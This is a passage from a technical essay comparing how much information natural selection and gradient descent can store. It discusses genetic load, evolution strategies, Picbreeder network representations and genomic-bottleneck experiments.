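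Yudkowsky reasoned that eliminating a harmful mutation takes about one death even if the mutation is mild, because a mutation that rarely kills spreads to more individuals before it disappears. By this reasoning, one bit of selection could protect only about 100 million bases, and the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

His own simulation contradicted this. With a mutation probability of 0.1 per site, he expected sexual populations to maintain 10 bits, but they maintained about 20. Wei Dai ran a faster version with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites, and found that the amount maintained rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount. Another commenter removed sex from the program. Populations then maintained about 6 bits at a rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05 and 27 at 0.025, so halving the rate only about doubled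 the amount. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, but not his broader view that evolution is slow.

A later summary on the forum LessWrong identifies the mistake. Each mutation may cost a death, but one death can remove many mutations. Recombination gives some offspring many more harmful mutations than others, and those offspring are the most likely to die. If individuals carry *m* harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation is about √*m*, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√*m*. In the example with a billion sites, this balances the ten new mutations when

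0.8√*m* = 10, or *m* ≈ 156

The population can therefore survive with about 156 harmful mutations per individual while keeping nearly all of its billion sites intact. This assumes that none of the mutations is fatal on its own, that mating is random and that the least fit half always dies. Natural selection is less exact, so real populations would carry more mutations or maintain fewer sites.

Watkins derived the same two scaling laws mathematically. If every genome must be exactly right and half the offspring die, selection can maintain at most ln 2/*u* sites, where *u* is the mutation rate per site. For a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million, that is 69 million sites. With recombination and a very long genome in which each site is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the maximum is proportional to 1/*u*². Reaching that maximum requires a population larger than about 1/(4*u*),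 or 25 million at the same mutation rate, far more than the effective size of 10,000 that Hledík and colleagues assume for humans.

They calculated how much information selection can maintain in smaller populations. Strong selection maintains about ln 2/*u* bits per unit of cost, whereas weak selection with free recombination maintains about

*N*/(*u*(1 + 4*Nu*)) bits per unit of cost

In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 sites maintained 88 bits at a cost of only 0.0012 per generation. Each site had the better variant only about two thirds of the time, but together the sites shifted the trait far from what chance would have produced.

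For a population of 10,000 with the mammalian mutation rate, the formula gives about a trillion bits per unit of cost. The genome can hold only 6 billion bits, so its length may be a tighter limit than mutation. No one yet knows how much of that capacity selection has filled. Less than 15 percent of the human genome shows detectable selection, so at two bits per base, those regions hold at most 900 million bits. Hledík and colleagues expect the true figure for those regions to be lower, because many different sequences would work equally well. But they also think weak selection could have stored a considerable amount in the rest of the genome.

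## Gradient descent and selection compared in bits and in experiments

Natural selection can store at most a few hundred bits per generation in a population like our ancestors'. Pretraining stores far more per update, mainly because gradient descent gets much more detailed feedback.

### What a gradient adds to a score

A guessing game that Richard Dawkins made famous shows how much the form of the feedback matters. The goal is to turn a random string of 23 letters into METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who learns only whether the whole string is right has to guess blindly. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, puts the expected time at 10²⁵ years, assuming one guess per second. If each correct letter stays fixed while the others keep changing, Arthur's formula gives about 100 tries.

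Locking the correct letters requires knowing which ones they are, and selection doesn't provide that information. An animal's survival depends on its whole genome, and nothing marks the variants that helped. Selection is more like a player who learns only how many letters are right, changes one random letter at a time, and undoes the change if the number falls. That takes about 2,200 tries, roughly 23 times as many as with locking, because each try changes only one of the 23 letters.

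| Feedback after each try | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| The correct letter for every position | 1 |
| Which positions are right | About 100 |
| How many positions are right | About 2,200 |
| Whether the whole string is right | About 3.5 × 10³² |

In pretraining, the correct token is available at every position, as in the first row. Backpropagation then calculates, very efficiently, how to change the network's parameters to make that token more likely. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token to run and about 6*N* to train. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on a passage gives a single number, the loss. Training on the same passage takes three times as much arithmetic and also gives 70 billion slopes, one for each parameter.

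The text and the current parameters completely determine those slopes, so the slopes don't contain 70 billion separate facts about the world, and the text limits what the network can learn from them. Backpropagation makes the information in the text usable, whereas a fitness score combines everything that went right or wrong in an organism's life into one number.

### The cost of estimating a gradient from random changes

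Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, train a network without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original towards the noise that went with high scores:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × noise)

If the noise is small enough, this update equals the gradient on average. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that this requires the noise on each of a network's *d* parameters to shrink faster than 1/√*d* as *d* grows. With larger noise, the update can grow without limit even on smooth, well-behaved functions.

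However, any single estimate is very inaccurate. Let *g* be the true gradient and *v* the noise added to one copy, with a variance of 1 for each parameter. For small changes, the copy's score shifts in proportion to *v*·*g*, so the copy contributes *v*(*v*·*g*) to the estimate. This averages out to *g*, but its average squared length is (*d* + 2) times that of *g*. The squared error is therefore *d* + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, and averaging over *K* copies divides it by *K*:

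relative squared error = (*d* + 1)/*K*

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of evolution strategies for large models, gives the same factor for a matrix of weights. To make the error as small as the gradient, the program needs about as many copies as the network has parameters. A network with a million parameters would need about a million runs, while backpropagation finds the exact gradient with as much computation as three runs.

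A simpler search, closer to mutation and selection, changes all of a network's parameters at random and keeps the change unless the loss rises. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with small enough mutations, this search is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that the average over many independent runs follows the gradient.

Any one run still wanders a lot. Suppose each of a million parameters changes by a random amount of typical size 1, in some small unit. The whole mutation then has a length of about 1,000, but it typically moves only about 1 unit along the gradient, and half the time in the wrong direction. Rejecting the harmful half leaves an average gain of 0.4 units per attempt. Almost all of the movement is at right angles to the gradient and does not lower the loss.

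These results support Buckman's view that selection and backpropagation are two ways of calculating the same kind of update, and they show how much the two can differ in the computation they require. But the results describe artificial mutations to a network's parameters, and natural populations can also recombine genes. Recombination tests many variants in new combinations at once, but each individual still provides only one result, its number of offspring.

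### A reward at the end of an episode

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, and a program or a person gives it a reward. A reward that only distinguishes right from wrong carries at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the model is right half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the reward carries about 0.01 bits on average. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the 1-bit maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the roughly 3 bits of surprise per token in pretraining.

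Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and natural selection, because its reward is as crude as a fitness score but the training still uses backpropagation. After a successful answer, the gradient shows how to change every parameter to make the model more likely to write that answer again. It doesn't show which of the answer's 10,000 tokens contributed to the success. The simplest method makes all of them more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, and relies on many attempts for the irrelevant changes to cancel out.

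With so little feedback, the starting point matters a lot. Karpathy told Patel that an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse came far too soon, because agents that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward. He said today's computer-using agents work because they start from a language model, which already has good representations.

### Bits stored and computation spent

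The loss-curve formula gives a rough estimate of how much a network stores during pretraining. The example here is Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its own loss curve would be the best evidence, but published scaling laws can stand in for it. They have the form

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The term with *N* stays the same throughout a training run, so it cancels along with *E*. *B* takes the place of *D₀*^*b* in the earlier formula, so the information absorbed is

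*b*/(1 − *b*) × *B* × *D*^(1−*b*)

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known constants in their 2022 paper on Chinchilla. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in that paper, found that the published formula fitted them poorly, and calculated new constants. With the 2022 values, the estimate is

0.28/0.72 × 410.7 × (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.72 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹¹ nats

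or 7.1 × 10¹¹ bits.

| Constants | *b* | *B* | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 410.7 | 710 billion bits |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.3658 | 2,085.43 | 390 billion bits |

The constants are very different, but the results are less than a factor of two apart. Both estimates assume that Llama 3's text was about as learnable as DeepMind's, and that the loss during one long run follows a formula fitted to the final losses of many separate runs. They also extrapolate far beyond those runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens. The formula gives unrealistically high losses for the first million or so tokens, but that part of the curve is too short to affect the total.

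A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include the number of parameters. It would give the same 390 to 710 billion bits for a model with only 1 billion parameters, which could hold only 3.6 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The 70-billion-parameter model's capacity of about 250 billion bits is also below both estimates. The formula tends to overestimate anyway, so 250 billion bits is a more reasonable upper figure for this model.

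That is still about 40 times the 6 billion bits that Hledík and colleagues give as the human genome's maximum capacity. The regions with detectable selection hold at most 900 million bits, and the model's capacity is about 280 times that. Even if the model had stored only a fifth of what it could hold, it would contain several times the genome's maximum.

If each update averages over 10 million tokens, the training run has 1.5 million updates, and storing 250 billion bits means adding about 170,000 bits per update. Under the assumptions in the last section, Hledík and colleagues' limit for humans was 600 bits per generation.

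Computation is harder to compare. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training run took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's total computation from the activity of nervous systems. She multiplied about 10²⁵ operations per second, for all animals alive at a given time, by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved. The total is 10⁴¹ operations, about 16 million billion times as many as in the training run.

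| | Pretraining of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored | Up to about 250 billion bits | At most 6 billion bits in the human genome |
| Information added at each step | Up to about 170,000 bits per update | At most about 600 bits per generation |
| Computation | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | About 10⁴¹ operations |
| Operations per stored bit | About 2.5 × 10¹³ | More than 10³¹ |

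The comparison in the last row is biased against evolution because it counts the computation of all animals but the stored information of only one species. Other species' genomes also hold information, although much of it is shared. Animals also used most of the 10⁴¹ operations to find food, escape predators and do everything else brains do, and only the outcome affected selection. Still, an adjustment of a few powers of ten wouldn't close a gap of nearly 18.

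Pretraining stores more information than evolution in total, per step and probably per operation. Evolution had a far larger budget of operations, so it may have found things that no single training run could. The third premise, that gradient descent provides far more guidance per step than selection, is well supported even under assumptions generous to evolution.

None of this makes the network more compact than the genome. In the earlier multiplication example, the table took up far more room than the rule and was a worse summary. A larger store of information usually means a looser bottleneck. Llama 3 and a genome also do such different jobs that their totals don't show how close either is to the shortest description that would work.

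### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested evolution strategies on existing language models, with just 30 noisy copies per update. Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed that these methods couldn't train networks with billions of parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The paper compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations.

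| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two set-ups) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models tested, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and kept the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning.

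The error formula makes this result surprising. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the relative squared error is about 230 million, so almost the whole update is noise. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, one possible explanation, that fine-tuning a pretrained model depends on relatively few directions in parameter space. Noise in the other directions would then do little harm. If only 300 directions mattered, the relative squared error within them would be about 10, and that noise could average out over a few dozen updates.

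They also point out that reinforcement learning explores by choosing tokens at random, so a long answer contains thousands of random choices, any of which might explain the reward. Evolution strategies instead add noise to the parameters once, and the noisy copy writes its whole answer without further randomness, which makes the reward easier to attribute.

Both methods in the experiment had only a score for each answer, so the result doesn't count against gradient descent on next-token prediction. It suggests that backpropagation loses much of its advantage when the only feedback is a score at the end. The experiment also doesn't show how well evolution strategies could build such models from scratch, since every model in it had already been pretrained with gradient descent.

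Sarkar and colleagues tried that harder task. The main obstacle was speed, because each noisy copy normally needs its own full set of random changes. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the changes to each weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. By the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this adds only about 0.4 percent to the sampling error. With large populations and models with billions of parameters, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

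They then trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per update. The model used only 8-bit whole numbers, which makes it hard to train with ordinary backpropagation. It reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs and number formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

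Both results are also poor for language models. Shannon got 3.32 bits per letter using only the frequencies of letter pairs, although he left out capitals and punctuation. Large models now reach about 0.55 bits per byte. The experiment shows that search by random variation can pretrain a language model, but training a very small one took around a million copies per update. Sarkar and colleagues found that large populations were necessary, and concluded that methods that use only one or two noisy copies for fine-tuning wouldn't work for pretraining.

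Evolution strategies may have an advantage in finding compact solutions. They improve the average score of many noisy copies of a network, so they favour solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which networks trained this way withstood random changes better than networks trained on a conventional estimate of the gradient. This tolerance could favour compact solutions, as the noise in ordinary training could. The effect should fade as the noise added to the copies gets smaller, because the update then approaches the ordinary gradient.

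### The same picture from two kinds of network

Ideally, to compare how well two methods organise a network, we would look inside two networks that do exactly the same thing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing them. Users could also continue from images that others had published. Over several years they found thousands of recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

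A small neural network produced each image by computing the colour of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. The random changes altered the network's weights and occasionally added neurons or connections, so networks started small and grew. One can also draw any neuron's activity as an image, and so see everything the network computes.

Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generates the skull into a standard layered form that produced exactly the same picture. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to match the skull's colour at every point. After training, the second network's picture looked identical to the first's.

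The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Some neurons corresponded to the overall shape, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The network trained with gradient descent had irregular patterns with no apparent relation to a skull. It seemed to build the two sides separately, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

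Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the bred network, some weights had a clear meaning, such as one that changed how wide the mouth opened and another that made the skull wink. In the other network, such changes only distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but also released the full set.

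Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same pattern in several separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The bred network came close to the opposite, which they call a unified factored representation. The results were similar for the butterfly and the apple, and for gradient descent on networks with a more common type of neuron. To check whether the second network was well organised in a way that single neurons don't reveal, they also looked at combinations of neurons and at random directions in the space of weights, and still found disorder.

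Selection produced the better-organised network with far less feedback than gradient descent, which is some evidence against the idea that richer feedback leads to better compression. Gradient descent received the correct colour for every point of the skull, while a user who picks one image out of 15 provides at most log₂ 15, or 3.9, bits per generation.

### Human breeders and open-ended search

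But Picbreeder is a poor model of natural selection. Its selectors were people, who had a lifetime of visual experience and tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people often find regular, compressible patterns beautiful. The networks may be well organised partly because people kept choosing images with simple structure. Natural selection, by contrast, favours a symmetrical body only if it helps the animal survive or reproduce.

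The search also had no fixed goal, since nobody set out to breed that skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical somewhere between the 20th and 36th steps, then developed something like a face, and became a skull only later. Each step built on regularities that were already there. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished picture, with no pressure to find symmetry first.

An older experiment suggests that whether the search has a fixed goal matters more than whether it uses evolution or gradient descent. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm without human breeders and made it aim for particular Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues infer that open-ended search may have been more important than the choice of algorithm, and they expect evolution towards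 a single fixed goal to produce fractured networks too. Natural evolution is also open-ended, and they compare the early symmetry in the skull image's ancestry to that of flatworms, whose two-sided body plan became the basis for a vast range of later animals. The experiment doesn't test this analogy.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the human breeders with AI models that can interpret images. The models followed the same procedure for 2,000 sessions, but by default they often published dozens of near-identical versions of one picture. The human collection scored higher on most measures of quality and variety. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities roughly closed the gap in variety of meaning, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures in the runs with many personalities were uninterpretable patterns. The breeder's preferences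 therefore affect what such a search finds, even when the algorithm stays the same. The study examined the pictures and their ancestry, not how the networks were organised.

A well-organised network is not necessarily the most compact one. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the shortest description of a single picture of a skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves. A network with such a control is easier to adapt, but may take more bits to describe. Their results are therefore better evidence about which networks are easy to adapt than about which are most compressed.

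It is also unclear how far they apply to language models. Training on a single picture puts little pressure on a network to find general rules, whereas a language model's training data contain the same regularities in millions of passages. Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in how language models behave. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. GPT-4o could replace particular numbers in a list but not particular words in a sentence, again in three trials each. These are small tests of old models, and an inconsistent answer can have other causes. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data may sometimes unify a network's separate methods, but they expect fracture to persist where data are scarce, such as at the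 frontiers of research.

### Better organisation without evolution

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find better-organised networks under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and trained it with gradient descent. Many of the retrained network's internal patterns became symmetrical, but it never became as well organised as the original. Part of the original's advantage therefore seems to come from its wiring, which Picbreeder could change and ordinary gradient descent can't.

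Do and colleagues also started with fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity nearly duplicated that of others. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer and more symmetrical. To measure organisation, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on all three test images, but only near a particular depth that differed between images. Three standard ways of removing weights left the same number of weights but scored zero on all three images, so a small network isn't necessarily well organised and it matters which connections remain.

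*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, added a pressure towards regularity directly to training. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress the first network's internal activity and reconstruct it. The first network is trained both to do its task well and to make its activity easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. On the butterfly, this gave a nearly identical picture with visibly more regular patterns inside the network.

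They also tested the method on grokking, with a transformer that learned division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical network took about 79,000 steps to get unseen problems right. Adding the autoencoder cut this by a factor of about 12 in the median case. Without weight decay, the autoencoder cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures don't include the training of the autoencoder.

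The experiment supports part of the second premise, because a network under direct pressure to have compressible representations learned the general rule sooner. But that pressure came from an extra term in the training objective, which ordinary next-token prediction doesn't have. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model.

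## What the genome compresses, and whether pretraining resembles evolution

The ordinary pretraining objective has no term that rewards compactness. Evolution may have favoured compactness without one, because nearly everything an animal inherits has to fit into a genome far too small to describe its brain. If that limit forced organisms towards short, general solutions, evolution could compress more strongly than pretraining does, even with much less guidance per step.

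### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

The human genome is about 750 megabytes. Patel and many others give 3 gigabytes, which is the size of a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, to say which neuron a given synapse leads to. A list of all 10¹⁴ synapses would take

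37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording how strong each synapse is would take a few more bits per synapse.

Very small brains don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits. The genome can hold 200 million. The worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next within an inbred strain. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

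The genomes of larger animals must therefore contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. The rule "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but that grid wouldn't do much. The rules also have to produce specific behaviour, because many animals can do complicated things with little or no practice. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador also describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

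The genome is 600,000 times too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain, but that factor doesn't measure how well the genome compresses one. An adult brain's connections include everything the person has learned, along with many accidents of growth. If every neuron connected to a thousand others at random, one sentence would describe the rule, but listing the connections would still take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has to specify only what matters at birth and how the brain should learn the rest, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

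### Growing a large network from a small one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether useful behaviour can pass through such a bottleneck by using a small neural network as the genome of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produces the whole large network.

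Training alternates between the two. The large network practises its task for a while, and the small one then learns to reproduce the large one's weights as closely as it can. Its imperfect copy replaces those weights, the large network practises again from there, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in the simplest experiment. The aim is to minimise

error before any practice + γ × size of the small network

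where γ sets the price of a larger genome. This resembles the two-part code of minimum description length, except that Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size in advance and then minimised the error. The table gives the results on images that neither network had seen. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
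|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, networks that had never played scored almost as well as fully trained ones, even at about 3,500-fold compression. The wiring pattern was essential, since shuffling the generated weights for the digit task cut accuracy to 10 percent, although the shuffled network then learned faster than usual.

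These ratios count parameters rather than bits, and they partly reflect waste in the original networks. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The ratios are also far below what a brain would need. Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, says in ScienceBlog's *AI Scientists Unlock Nature's Data Compression Secret* that the cortex could hold about 280 terabytes, which implies 400,000-fold compression. In principle the method could compress larger networks much further, because the length of the labels grows slowly with the number of neurons. Ten binary digits can label about a thousand neurons, and 37 can label 10¹¹.

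### What a tighter bottleneck improved

Shuvaev and colleagues found that a network that started from compressed digit weights learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. They had expected the bottleneck to keep general features and drop the details of one task, but it didn't do this with the digits. They attribute the failure to the simplicity of the digit task, which a network can solve without learning anything general about images.

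Compressed weights from the colour photographs did speed up learning on another task, reading house numbers. They helped as much as a direct copy of the original weights, although the small network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the experimenters transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers had specialised in the original photographs.

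The clearest benefit came with only 4.9-fold compression, in a simulation where a two-legged cheetah learns to run. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while those grown from a small network ran normally. After a direct transfer to an environment with 50 percent stronger gravity, the networks that had started from random weights improved much more slowly, because they first had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

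A tight bottleneck can therefore favour solutions that carry over to new conditions, much as the second premise suggests for limited capacity. But it can't make training on a narrow task produce general skills, because the shortest description of a narrow skill may be just as narrow. It also didn't speed up learning in these experiments. On the photographs, compressed networks started with higher accuracy and then followed the same learning curve as ordinary ones.

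Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) found similar advantages in a memory test in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks read a string of zeros and ones and reported whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of ones, for every *n* up to a limit that rose during training. Each increase added a copy of the same module. With 80 neurons per module, training the connections to a new module directly requires adjusting 6,400 more weights, whereas a small network that generates those connections hardly has to grow. Networks with small modules also withstood random changes to their weights better if a small network had generated their connections.

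Both experiments trained the small network by gradient descent, not natural selection. In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what the large network learns also passes back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals. The results are evidence about the bottleneck, and engineers could add one to gradient descent. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later variant in which the small network specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value.

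### Whether selection favours short genomes

Genome size forces compression only if space in the genome is limited, and in animals it doesn't seem to be. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Zador suggests that since the human genome could have been much larger, its limited size may be an advantage. But genome size in animals may mostly reflect how fast surplus DNA builds up and how fast chance deletions remove it. Nearly half of the human genome consists of mobile sequences that have copied themselves into new places, most of which do nothing useful for us. A few hundred extra bases do a large animal almost no harm, and selection can't reliably remove a variant whose disadvantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, or about 0.01 percent for an effective population of 10,000.

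Viruses show the effects of strong selection for short genomes. The hepatitis B virus genome has about 3,200 bases, all of them inside genes. More than half of them belong to two overlapping genes, so the same bases specify parts of two proteins. A virus has to fit its genome into a tiny shell and copy it quickly. Many RNA viruses also mutate so often that a long genome would rarely be copied intact.

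Animals are under no comparable pressure on total genome length, but selection has a limited capacity to find useful bases and protect them from mutation. A trait that depends on a few exact bases is therefore easier to evolve and keep than one that depends on many. Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument to explain human friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes couldn't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, but a handful of them could make people who actually cared about their friends. Gradient descent can encode a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so they argue that it has less need for such shortcuts.

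Their argument gives a reason to expect natural selection to favour simple solutions more strongly than gradient descent does, but it depends on selection gaining only a few bits per generation. If the rate was closer to the limit of several hundred bits that Hledík and colleagues derived, simple solutions would have a smaller advantage.

### The running costs of a brain

Selection also acts on how much energy and material a brain takes to build and run. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Short connections save both space and energy. In 2006 Beth Chen and colleagues calculated which positions for a roundworm's neurons would minimise the total length of its wiring, and most of the real neurons were close to those positions. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for only about 1 percent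 of its neurons to be highly active at once. Ordinary pretraining doesn't penalise a network for its internal activity.

This pressure favours economy, but not always compactness. A brain could represent one of 100 equally likely objects with a binary code of seven neurons, about three of them active on average. It could also give each object its own neuron, which takes 100 neurons but keeps only one active at a time. If active neurons use a lot of energy and idle ones use little, the second code is better, even though it needs about 14 times as many neurons.

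### Simple forms without selection for simplicity

Evolution may produce compact designs even when they bring no advantage, because mutation produces simple forms more often. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with *M* keys, a monkey has one chance in *M*¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing "01" 500 times in a row. If the monkey is typing a computer program instead, it needs only a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to one in *M*²¹. Genomes are more like programs than finished text, because an organism grows by following them.

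They tested this in a simulation where square tiles assembled into larger shapes. The genome determined which edges stuck together, and every shape of exactly 16 tiles had the same top fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 percent of the outcomes. Symmetrical shapes can be built by reusing a few kinds of edge, so more genomes produce them.

The same pattern appears in real molecules. Among protein complexes made of six units, the most common arrangements are symmetrical and need few different kinds of contact. RNA strands of 30 letters could fold into about 3 million structures, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Each structure's frequency in the database had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in randomly generated sequences.

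How much of this applies to brains is unknown. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the bias in biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of how bodies develop. It warns that clear evidence of the bias will be harder to find in the development of real animals than in molecules.

The bias also gives evolution no particular advantage over gradient descent. Researchers have applied the same bound, which limits how often a simple outcome appears, to random settings of a network's parameters. Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient descent arrived at particular functions about as often as random sampling did. If that holds for large language models, both processes share a bias toward simplicity that doesn't depend on limited storage capacity.

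### What pretraining corresponds to

Comparing a genome to a trained network makes sense only if pretraining does a job similar to evolution's. Karpathy thinks it roughly does. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which takes a great deal of built-in ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate internet documents instead, a process he calls "crappy evolution."

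Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that "some miraculous compression" must be going on in the genome, but answered that pretraining gives the network both facts and general procedures, such as the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts get in the way, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", which in effect means compressing more than pretraining does.

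Alexander compares evolution to AI companies rather than to pretraining. Evolution produced a brain that learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and AI companies designed networks that learn by predicting the next token. He argues that the genome is too small for it to be worth storing things like how to walk or which animals are good to eat, let alone a person's native language. On this view, the genome corresponds to the training program, which specifies the network's design and objective. Patel similarly thinks evolution found good settings and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce), while the equivalent of training a model's parameters happens during life.

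If that is right, the bottleneck to compare with the genome is the training program. A basic program for training a language model fits in a few hundred lines of code, not counting standard software libraries, which is far smaller than the genome's 750 megabytes. The trained parameters would correspond to an adult's synapses, which never have to pass through a genome.

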